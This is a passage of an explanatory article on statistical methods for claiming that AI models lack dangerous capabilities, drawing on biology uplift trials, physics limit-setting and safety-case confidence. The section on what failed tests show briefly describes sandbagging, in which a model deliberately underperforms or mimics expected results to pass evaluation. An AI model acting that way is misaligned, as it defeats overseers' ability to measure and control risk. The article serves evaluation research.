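(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies use it for side effects that no trial participant had. The exact formula also works at other confidence levels, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* describes as useful for small early trials.

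| Attempts, all failures | Exact 95% limit on the success rate | Rule of three |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 77 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Ruling out a success rate of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 299 failures in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁸ is just above 0.05. Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic when they run 59 simulations, and 59 failures in a row would rule out a rate of 5 percent.

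A computer can run 299 automated attempts in an afternoon. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight sets of test prompts and found that seven were large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1 percent, but none could rule out 0.1 percent. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would have a 73 percent chance of producing none on one widely used set of 313 prompts. Evaluators would need about 300,000 prompts to rule out a rate of one in 100,000, and Kaur concludes that safety claims about such rare harms need other kinds of evidence.

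The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, so a model that fails on one is likely to fail on the others. Kaur calculates that with ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between them, 1.9 prompts provide only as much information as one independent prompt. The 299 failures would then count as about 157 independent ones. If an expert tries a hundred approaches in a row and adjusts each one based on the last, they count as only one independent attempt.

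A clean result may also mean that the test couldn't detect the capability. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who see zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. Kaur addresses this problem with a positive control, in which evaluators run the same test on a model known to have the capability and record how often the test detects it.

### Making absence the claim to prove

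An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no effect and checks whether the data contradict this. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reverse the assumption in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a workshop paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. Their one-sided test assumes that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold. Evaluators can claim that the capability is absent only if they observe so few successes that the result would be improbable at the threshold rate. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a safety case does.

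The test can also allow some successes. With a 1 percent threshold, one success in 473 attempts is as convincing as none in 299. The longer test is often better because it is less likely to fail a model whose true rate is well below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent has a 26 percent chance of at least one success in 299 attempts, which would fail the shorter test. Its chance of failing the longer test, by having two or more successes in 473 attempts, is 8 percent.

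Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential version, in which evaluators check the results after every attempt and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The evaluators calculate how much more probable the results so far would be at a low success rate than at the threshold. If the low rate is 0.1 percent and the threshold is 1 percent, each failure multiplies this ratio by 1.009 and each success divides it by ten. Evaluators can claim absence when the ratio reaches 20, because a model at the threshold has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. If the ratio falls far enough, they stop without making the claim. If every attempt fails, the ratio reaches 20 after 332 attempts, 30 percent fewer than the 473 in the fixed plan. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi estimate an average saving of up to 40 percent when the capability is absent.

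This flexibility matters because developers are tempted to keep testing after a bad result. A developer who plans 299 attempts, sees a success and continues until the ordinary limit falls below 1 percent has an error rate above the stated 5 percent. The sequential test accounts for repeated checking. It suits automated tasks better than laboratory trials, where most participants work at the same time and the results arrive weeks later.

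Testing many capabilities raises the chance of a false conclusion. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten independent capabilities and evaluators test each at the 5 percent level, they have a 40 percent chance of wrongly declaring at least one absent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent among the ten tests, which raises the requirement for each from 299 failures with no successes to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a correction based on Simes's method, which ranks the results and requires less evidence from each when several are strong. A developer who releases a model only if it passes all ten tests doesn't need either correction for that decision, because a dangerous model would have to pass the test for its dangerous capability by mistake, and the chance of that is already at most 5 percent.

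Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported a capability as absent had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

### What the Active Site trial rules out

In a laboratory trial, some novices succeed without any AI model, so evaluators have to compare novices who have a model with novices who don't. The best example is the Active Site trial, in which 153 novices did laboratory work over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a description of each goal, but no instructions for reaching it. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling two pieces of circular DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

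Hong and colleagues report that 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent) completed all three. The difference was far from significant. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

A finding of "no significant difference" is much weaker than a low upper limit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because far fewer people finished, the trial had, by their calculation, a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Even if the models had doubled the odds, the most likely result would still have been no significant difference. Active Site notes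 that one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially. Two more completions in the AI group would have changed the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

At a completion rate of 6.6 percent, a trial of a model with no effect would need roughly 500 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate. That is more than six times as many as Active Site had.

The result is more reassuring in percentage points. The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 points lower than the control group's, and the one-sided 95 percent upper limit on the rise is about 5 points. The same trial would support an inability claim if the harm threshold were a rise of 10 points, as in the invented example, but not if it were a doubling. Points are the natural scale if the trial reproduces the real task. Hong and colleagues simplified some steps and left out others, such as obtaining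 materials, so fewer people would probably succeed in reality, and a multiple may carry over better than a difference. A developer has to choose both the scale and the threshold before the trial.

The individual tasks were more informative because more people completed some of them. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better on micropipetting, virus production and measuring RNA, and slightly worse on assembling DNA.

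To use all of this, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model, which combines the data with starting assumptions about plausible effects and gives a probability distribution for the answer. The model pools the five tasks while letting the effect of AI differ between them. It produced two estimates:

| Estimate | Ratio of success rates | 95% credible interval | Probability that AI helps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
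| The three core tasks together | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 78% |
| A new task of the same general kind | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 86% |

For the core tasks, the raw ratio is below 1, but the pooled estimate is above 1 because it also uses the AI group's better results on other tasks. Pooling the data this way is reasonable, but Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

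The two rows differ much as a confidence limit and a prediction limit do. The upper row describes the tasks that participants attempted. The lower row also allows for AI having a different effect on an untested task, which raises the top of the interval from 2.35 to 2.62. Someone trying to build a weapon would face tasks other than these five, so an inability claim needs the lower row. But its width depends on how much the effect varies between tasks, and five tasks give about as poor an estimate of that variation as six anchors give of the scatter between models. The lower row also allows only for new tasks, not for different AI models.

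### Five or ten people in each group

Smaller trials are much easier to run. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which five people had access to OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had the internet alone. They tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had succeeded.

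The apparent uplift is therefore threefold on one attempt and 1.3-fold on two. Both figures are very imprecise because each person accounts for 20 percentage points. Three successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate as high as 92 percent, by the exact one-sided limit. Experts also gave brief guidance to participants who were stuck, which could hide some of the benefit of AI.

The Los Alamos researchers preferred detailed description to statistical power partly because people and circumstances vary too much for formal hypothesis tests. This approach suits a study meant to discover how uplift happens, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to claim that uplift is small. A trial with ten people can provide evidence of large uplift if nearly everyone with the model succeeds and nobody without it does, but it can't rule out moderate uplift.

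Anthropic nevertheless used a trial of about this size in a release decision. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Specialists at Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had decided that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 times or more would add significant risk.

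| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---:|---:|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Both estimates were below 2.8. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not reach the level requiring stricter safeguards. It judged Opus 4 too close to that level to rule out the need for them, so it released Opus 4 with those safeguards as a precaution. Other evidence, including sessions in which biodefence experts questioned the models, supported these conclusions.

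The decision about Opus 4 was sensible, and in effect it left a safety margin by judgement. Calculating an upper limit would have made that margin explicit, and might also have changed the view of Sonnet 4. Both uplift figures are ratios to the same control score of 25 percent. If the control group's true average were 15 percent, which is within the reported range, Sonnet 4's score of 42 percent would give an uplift of exactly 2.8. If the ± figures are 95 percent intervals, the one-sided 95 percent upper limits are about 3.1 times for Sonnet 4 and 4.6 times for Opus 4, both between Anthropic's two thresholds. If they are instead standard deviations among the participants, the limit for Sonnet 4 is about 2.5 times, which is below the lower threshold.

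### Effects the trial could not have seen

A direct limit can also be too low, a problem physicists have studied in searches for new particles. In these searches, they count events in a detector. Some events come from known processes (the background), and a new particle would add more (the signal). If they count few events, they can put an upper limit on the signal.

Suppose researchers expect 3.4 background events and count none, which happens by chance about 3 percent of the time. The ordinary 95 percent limit on the total is 3.0 events. Subtracting the background leaves a limit of −0.4 on the signal, which rules out every possible signal, including zero. More generally, *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) explains that the ordinary method wrongly excludes one in twenty effects to which an experiment has no sensitivity.

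Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, introduced a correction called CLs for searches at an earlier accelerator. For counts, it is

CLs = chance of a count this low with signal and background ÷ chance of a count this low with background alone

They exclude the signal only if this ratio is 0.05 or less. If the experiment can hardly distinguish the two cases, the two chances are nearly equal, so the ratio is close to 1 and the signal is not excluded. If the experiment is sensitive, a low count is likely without the signal, so the denominator is close to 1 and the result is close to that of the ordinary test. With zero events, the CLs limit on the signal is 3.0 whatever the background, which matches the rule of three. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) works through a case with three events and the same background, in which the limit on the signal rises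 from 4.35 with the ordinary method to 5.21 with CLs.

Laboratory trials with very low completion rates have the same weakness. The background is the number of people who would have finished with the internet alone, and the signal is the number of extra people who finish because of the AI model. Suppose evaluators know that 2 percent of novices complete a hard task without AI, and the harm threshold is a doubling to 4 percent. They give the model to 77 people, and nobody finishes. The exact upper limit on the completion rate is 3.8 percent, so by the ordinary method they have ruled out a doubling.

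The chance of seeing no completions is 4.3 percent if the model doubles the completion rate and only 21 percent if it has no effect. CLs, the ratio of the two, is 0.20, far above the 0.05 cutoff. The trial was too small to tell a harmless model from a dangerous one, and the evaluators were lucky to get a result that looked conclusive.

Whether the Active Site trial excludes a doubling depends on the background, which is the completion rate in the internet-only group. If that rate were known to be exactly 6.6 percent, a doubling would give four or fewer completions in the AI group 2.0 percent of the time, and CLs would be 0.047, just low enough to exclude it. But the 6.6 percent estimate is based on only five completions. If the true rate were 4 percent, a doubling to 8 percent would give four or fewer completions 25 percent of the time, and neither method would exclude it.

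CLs excludes fewer possible effects in return for protection when the experiment has no sensitivity, according to *Bayes and Frequentism* (2013). Its actual error rate is below the stated 5 percent, so its limits are wider than necessary. With an alternative, the power-constrained limit, physicists set a floor in advance and report either the ordinary limit or the floor, whichever is higher. For one Higgs boson search, *Combined CDF and D0 Upper Limits on Standard Model Higgs Boson Production* (2011) calculated that using this method instead of CLs would increase the range of masses expected to be excluded by about 40 percent.

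In the example with 77 people, one completion is a typical result for a harmless model, so the evaluators could set the floor at the limit for that result. They would then report a limit of 6.0 percent instead of 3.8 percent, and could not claim to have ruled out a doubling. A floor is easier to explain in a safety case than a ratio of two probabilities, and setting one requires evaluators to work out what their trial can detect before they pay for it. When completions are rare, either correction is better than an ordinary limit because the burden of proof is on the developer.

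Developers also need to decide in advance to report an upper limit. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a guide to statistical practice in physics, warns against choosing between a two-sided interval and an upper limit after seeing the data, because that choice makes the stated coverage wrong. A developer who publishes an upper limit only when a trial shows no significant uplift makes this mistake.

### One trial, one model

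Even a good limit applies only to what the trial tested. In the Active Site trial, novices with four hours of training in using the models worked with a changing mixture of mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. People may learn to use the models better, and other companies may build tools around them.

Trials are also too slow for most release decisions. One of the Active Site researchers, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out during the trial's eight weeks of laboratory work. Cost was less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million spent on one well-known biology benchmark, and adding another model is fairly easy once participants are in place. It was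 harder to find people able to run such a study, which took a team of four more than a year.

The METR article therefore proposes running perhaps two trials a year to check the cheap tests that companies run on every model in between. It limits the proposal to releases that a company can reverse, since a trial might show months later that a model needed stronger safeguards. Between trials, the company has no direct bound for its newest model. It has to argue from the test scores that this model helps novices no more than the models in the trials did, which again requires a relation between scores and outcomes.

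## The case that no interval from a few anchors is enough

Some researchers think test scores cannot show that a model is incapable of something, whichever statistical bound a company calculates. Solving a problem shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may only have needed better instructions, better tools or more training. A low score therefore does not set an upper limit on what the model can do.

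### What a failed test shows

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do. Their best example is a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Another team then gave the same model different tools and instructions, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. An interval around the original 5 percent would not have accounted for this difference, however many items the test had, because the weak set-up affected every item.

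This objection is less damaging to a fitted relation than to a raw score. If evaluators test the anchors and the new model in the same way, and miss about the same amount of ability each time, the fitted line already accounts for what they miss. But if the set-up suits the new model worse than it suited the anchors, the line predicts too little uplift. Suppose a model scores 43 on the cheap test, just under the prediction limit's cut-off of 43.8, but would have scored 60 if evaluators had taken as much care as they did with the anchors. The line predicts 6.6 points of uplift when it should predict 10.1. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a capability claim is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it describes how testers elicited the capability. Evaluators would therefore have to publish the set-up along with the line, and keep to that set-up when they test new models.

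Barnett and Thiergart also concede that misuse is easier to assess than the risk from an AI system acting on its own. For misuse, evaluators need to find only what human attackers could find. They can gain an advantage over them by testing a version without safety training, or by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on the dangerous task. The advantage disappears if the company publishes the model's weights or someone steals them.

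OpenAI used this approach before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological threat tasks that allowed web browsing and at capture-the-flag hacking challenges. The resulting models still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both areas. This result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

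That is much better evidence of inability than a failed prompt, and it answers part of the objection. A team with more money or a better training method could still get further. The comparison with o3 is also reassuring only if OpenAI classified o3 correctly.

The worry that a model might underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging, is harder to answer. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that an evaluator can certify only the differences it can detect. A sufficiently capable model could reproduce whatever result the evaluator expects, so pressing the model harder would not help, though improving the evaluator could. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the worst behaviour found in testing as only a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour, and says that established methods cannot give high-confidence assurances about worst-case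 risk. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the limits of evaluation create uncertainty and do not prove that a dangerous capability exists.

### Error the interval does not count

A prediction limit accounts only for error in the fitted line and for the new AI model's distance from that line. Its calculation assumes that the relation is linear, that deviations from the line are normally distributed, that the new model resembles the anchors, and that the testers did their job equally well each time. If any of these assumptions is false, the limit doesn't account for the resulting error.

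UK AISI advises that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results near the threshold, mainly because of this second kind of error. It expects growing uncertainty about whether the tests represent the real capability, whether the threshold is in the right place and whether the model is sandbagging. More anchor studies would narrow the interval but wouldn't settle any of these questions. AISI expects that developers of more capable systems will also need other arguments, such as ones about safeguards.

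Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a simple way to include the missing error. A risk estimate is really the probability of the bad outcome *if the argument behind it is sound*. The full probability is

P(bad outcome) = P(bad outcome if sound) × P(sound) + P(bad outcome if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a developer uses a 95 percent limit and has 20 percent doubt about its assumptions. For a model exactly at the cut-off, the case where the assumptions hold adds 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 to the probability that the model exceeds the harm threshold. If the assumptions are wrong, the developer doesn't know how likely the model is to exceed the threshold, so the most cautious choice is to treat it as certain. That case adds 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, which brings the total to 24 percent, almost five times the stated error rate.

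Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, derived the same worst case for safety-critical software. With doubt x and a claimed failure probability y, the bound is x + y − xy. Because x and y play identical roles, a stricter statistical limit can't make up for doubt about the assumptions:

| Doubt about the assumptions | Worst-case error, 95% limit (cut-off 43.8) | Worst-case error, 99% limit (cut-off 30.5) |
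|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 5% | 1% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 24% | 20.8% |

With 20 percent doubt, moving from a 95 to a 99 percent limit makes the developer's cut-off score 13 points stricter but lowers the worst-case error by only about 3 percentage points. To reduce that error to 5 percent with the stricter limit, the developer would have to cut the doubt to about 4 percent.

Twenty percent doubt is reasonable, since four assumptions, each held with 95 percent confidence, can together produce that much. But it is excessive to treat the model as certainly dangerous whenever an assumption fails. A slightly curved relation, for example, would not make every model scoring 43 dangerous. If half of such models exceeded the threshold when the assumptions failed, the total would be 14 percent instead of 24. The choice of half is a judgement, though, and the anchors are of little help in making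 it.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake hardly matters here, because it adds at most a tenth of a percentage point to a 5 percent error rate. Ord and colleagues were writing about risks such as a particle collider destroying the Earth, where the same chance of a mistake can far exceed an estimated risk of one in a billion. The sceptics' case against a 95 percent limit therefore needs substantial doubt, which is most likely to come from the assumptions about elicitation and the choice of outcome.

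### How safety engineers express the doubt

Assurance 2.0 is a method for judging how much confidence a safety case deserves. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes four things to assess: whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, whether the case survives deliberate attempts to refute it, and what risks remain. Reviewers record each specific doubt as a "defeater", which the developer must refute, fix or openly accept as a remaining risk.

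Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to one fragment of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that a company would detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The fragment has seven components that all have to be true. Adding up the doubts about each component gives a cautious lower bound on confidence, while multiplying the probabilities assumes that the components are independent. With illustrative figures, adding gave a confidence of zero and multiplying gave 20 percent. Reaching 95 percent confidence in the whole fragment would take about 99.3 percent confidence in every component, which Barrett and colleagues thought very hard to achieve.

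They also asked language models, acting as a panel of experts, to estimate how likely each of eight doubts about the template was to hold up. Seven of the estimates were between 62 and 73 percent, including 68 percent for the doubt that aggregated scores miss real capabilities. Further work on the case should reduce these figures, and there is no record of similar cases to check them against.

Many safety engineers distrust such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively and one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves put little weight on the absolute values and recommend using the numbers for comparisons, such as finding the weakest part of an argument. Breaking a step into smaller, better-justified steps can also lower the calculated confidence, which penalises a developer for being thorough.

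In conservative Bayesian inference, an expert states only one or two beliefs about how often a system fails, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic distribution consistent with them. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a full distribution of belief, which few experts can honestly supply. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an expert who is 99 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 2,000 uses. Before any testing, the worst-case failure probability is about 1 in 95, because the expert's remaining 1 percent of belief could all be on a system that always fails. After 50 tests without a failure, it drops to about 1 in 1,750. The worst-case probability never drops below 1 in 2,000, however many more tests the system passes, unless the expert also allows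 some chance that the system is perfect.

These results still assume that the tests are representative and that the testers notice every failure. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, also allowed for doubt about whether the tests are independent. As failure-free tests accumulated in their model, confidence in the system rose, peaked and then fell towards zero.

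An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose evaluators think there is an 80 percent chance that a model is safe, meaning that it succeeds at a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts, and a 15 percent chance that it is dangerous and succeeds once in 100. The remaining 5 percent is the chance that it is dangerous but the test can't detect its successes. If every attempt is recorded as a failure, their confidence that the model is safe rises to 91 percent after 299 attempts, then falls to 85 percent after 1,000 and 44 percent after 3,000. A safe model should succeed about three times in 3,000 attempts, so a faulty test is by then the more likely explanation.

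*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach to the probability that software will run without failure in future. This work all concerns repeated pass-or-fail tests, so it doesn't directly give a limit for a line through six anchors. But it suggests that adding thousands of questions to a benchmark is a poor response to the worry that the benchmark misses the relevant skill.

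### The relation depends on the outcome

The choice of outcome is also an assumption, and studies of novices show how much results can depend on it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared people with and without AI models on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants had no science background and alternated between the two conditions. Another 47 had science backgrounds and programming experience and worked in only one condition. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, with an odds ratio of 4.16 (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87).

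The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The Active Site trial used models from the same period and found no clear gain in hands-on laboratory work. A developer who anchored the fitted relation to computer tasks could therefore find large uplift, while one who anchored it to laboratory work could find none. Each could calculate a correct interval for the chosen outcome, but neither interval would show that the other outcome led to a different decision.

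The contrast is weaker than it looks. The laboratory trial was too small to exclude a doubling of the completion rate, and it used different participants and tasks. Results also varied among the computer tasks. On a long virology problem, people with AI scored 53 percent and people without it scored 58 percent, possibly because everyone had received the key scientific paper.

The relationship between a model's own score and the score of a novice using it also varied between tests. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 percent and novices with AI scored 25 percent. On a test about human pathogens, both scored 41 percent, so the test with the higher model score had the lower novice score. Because this compares different tests, a line fitted to several models on one test might still be accurate, but evaluators can't use a line fitted for one task on another.

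### Asking experts instead

If the statistics rest on so much judgement, a developer might simply ask experts for their judgement of the uplift. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a test of this by the Forecasting Research Institute. Before the Active Site results were known, the institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. The median forecasts were:

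| Group | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual rates, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, but the groups were small and the differences were not statistically significant. The ranking also depends on the question. For relative uplift, the virologists' medians imply an increase of a third and the superforecasters' imply a doubling, so the virologists were closer to the small effect that the trial found.

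All three groups overestimated how much AI would help. Overestimating is the safer error for an inability claim, but one trial can't show whether experts usually make it. After seeing the results, forecasters expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and the middle half of their forecasts ran only from 6 to 7.5 percent. Chance alone would move the result of a same-size trial by about 3 points in either direction, so the narrow range shows how closely the forecasters agreed, not how accurately they could predict the result.

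Expert forecasts are useful for questions that no anchor study covers. The institute asked experts to suppose that a later trial found a fivefold uplift, with 25 percent of novices succeeding with AI and 5 percent without. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent in that case. A developer needs some judgement like this to connect a laboratory outcome to actual harm. But a forecast used in place of the fitted relation depends on unproven assumptions too, and they are harder to see.

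### A decision is made anyway

The sceptics are right that no interval from a few anchors proves inability. But the company must either release the model or hold it back, and refusing to calculate a limit doesn't postpone that choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* argues that when a choice is unavoidable, we have to work with rough and contested probabilities. It compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to support their warnings. UK AISI adds that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making an inability argument, and that writing it out makes disagreements easier to find.

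Writing out a formal probabilistic argument can also show that a claim is outlandish and identify a more modest one that evidence could support, as Strigini (2025) described in a workshop talk. British nuclear regulators faced a similar situation with the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. Bishop and colleagues recount that the software meant to shut the reactor down in an emergency was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a backup. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and later testing supported it.

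Barnett and Thiergart's own remedy is compatible with publishing an upper limit. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), they propose that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one to outside experts. These assumptions include that the proxy tasks are valid and that testers drew out the model's abilities. They also propose that development stop if the justification is inadequate. If an upper limit were published with such a list, reviewers could test it by changing one assumption and seeing how far the limit moves.

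Ord and colleagues point out that a second argument can reduce the remaining doubt if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. If two independent arguments each have a 20 percent chance of being unsound, both would be unsound only 4 percent of the time, which would lower the worst-case error from 24 to about 9 percent. But arguments about the same model are rarely so independent. For example, a fitted relation and a small direct trial both assume that success in the laboratory predicts success outside it.

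The calculation also helps in deciding which further work to fund. Of the 24 percent, 4 percentage points come from the statistical limit and 20 from doubt about the assumptions. Another anchor study that only made the line more precise could remove at most part of the 4 points. Fine-tuning the new model for the dangerous task, or running a study with a different outcome, could reduce the 20.

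## From the width of the bound to a cut-off on the cheap score

A developer looking for a cut-off uses an upper limit in reverse, starting from the harm threshold and solving for the score. For the 10-point threshold, the six invented anchors give these answers at the 95 percent level:

| Basis of the claim | Multiplier at the cut-off | Cut-off score | Safety margin | Anchored models it would clear |
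|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Fitted line alone | 0 | 59.6 | 0 | A, B, C, D |
| Confidence limit | 0.96 | 53.0 | 6.6 | A, B, C, D |
| Prediction limit | 2.30 | 43.8 | 15.8 | A, B, C |
| 95/95 tolerance limit | 4.33 | 29.9 | 29.7 | A |
| Conformal bound | none | none | none | none |

The multiplier is the number of residual standard deviations by which the limit lies above the fitted line. It determines the safety margin in a simple way. At the cut-off, the fitted value plus the allowance for uncertainty is exactly 10. The line reaches 10 by itself at 59.6, so between the two scores it has to rise by the whole of that allowance. Dividing the allowance by the slope gives the distance:

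safety margin = multiplier × s / slope

For these anchors, s divided by the slope is 1.409/0.2057 = 6.85, so each unit of the multiplier adds 6.85 points to the margin on the cheap test. The prediction limit's multiplier is 2.30, which gives a margin of 2.30 × 6.85 = 15.8 points.

The formula is exact if it uses the multiplier at the cut-off, which the developer doesn't know in advance. The multiplier changes slowly near the average score, so its value at the average gives a good first estimate. For the prediction limit, the estimate matches the exact value of 15.8. For the confidence limit, the estimate is 6.0 and the exact value is 6.6, because that cut-off is farther from the average and slope uncertainty is a larger part of the total.

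A shallow slope lowers the cut-off as much as wide scatter does. If the slope were half as steep but the line still reached 10 points at a score of 59.6, the prediction limit's cut-off would fall from 43.8 to 25.1. Doubling the scatter instead would lower it by the same amount. In both cases the margin more than doubles, from 15.8 to 34.5 points, because uncertainty about the slope also has a larger effect.

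There is some reason to expect shallow slopes in biology, meaning that benchmark scores may rise much faster than uplift does. Hong and colleagues point out that many benchmarks use expert-written questions full of technical terms, yet people often read the scores as predictions of how useful a model will be to novices. A model could gain 20 points by answering questions that no novice would know how to ask. In their trial, participants with AI models also became less confident between weeks 2 and 8 that the models were helpful, while those without them became more confident. We can't estimate a slope from one trial with a mixture of models.

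### Solving for the score

Statisticians call this calculation inverse estimation or calibration. The simplest method, which goes back to *The Interpretation of Certain Regression Methods* (Eisenhart, 1939), is to find the outcome on the fitted line and read off the corresponding score. *investr* (Greenwell and Schubert Kabban, 2014), a paper about software for these problems, gives an example with 32 water samples that contained known amounts of arsenic. A fitted line related each sample's field-test reading to its true amount. For a new sample with a reading of 3.0, the estimated true amount was 2.93, with a 90 percent interval from 2.60 to 3.26.

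The interval is harder to find than the estimate, because the estimate involves dividing by a slope that is itself uncertain. The usual solution, which the British statistician Edgar Fieller also derived, is to find where a horizontal line at the chosen outcome crosses the limits around the fitted line. With x̂ for the score at which the fitted line reaches the harm threshold and b for the slope, the cut-off is

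cut-off = x̂ − [(t × s/b) × √((1 − g) × (c + 1/n) + (x̂ − x̄)²/Sxx) − g × (x̂ − x̄)] / (1 − g)

where g = t² × s² / (b² × Sxx)

Setting c to 1 gives the cut-off for the prediction limit, and setting it to 0 gives the cut-off for the confidence limit. In an example of the second case, Greenwell and Schubert Kabban estimate that crystals need 15.9 hours to grow to an *average* weight of 8 grams, with a 95 percent interval from 14.7 to 17.2 hours. The tolerance limit has no such formula, so evaluators have to search for its cut-off numerically.

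The quantity g measures how uncertain the slope is compared with its size, and for the six anchors it is only 0.122. Multiplying the square root by t × s/b gives 15.63. Subtracting g × 14.58, which is 1.78, and dividing by 1 − g, which is 0.878, gives a margin of 15.8 and a cut-off of 43.8. As g approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the calculation breaks down.

### How many anchors are worth paying for

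The next table gives the multipliers at the average score for different numbers of anchors. The last column converts the prediction multiplier into points on the cheap test, using the invented example's 6.85:

| Anchors | Confidence multiplier | Prediction multiplier | Approximate prediction margin |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3.65 | 7.29 | 49.9 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 3.26 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 2.30 | 15.8 |
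| 10 | 0.59 | 1.95 | 13.4 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 1.78 | 12.2 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 1.73 | 11.8 |
| No end | 0 | 1.64 | 11.3 |

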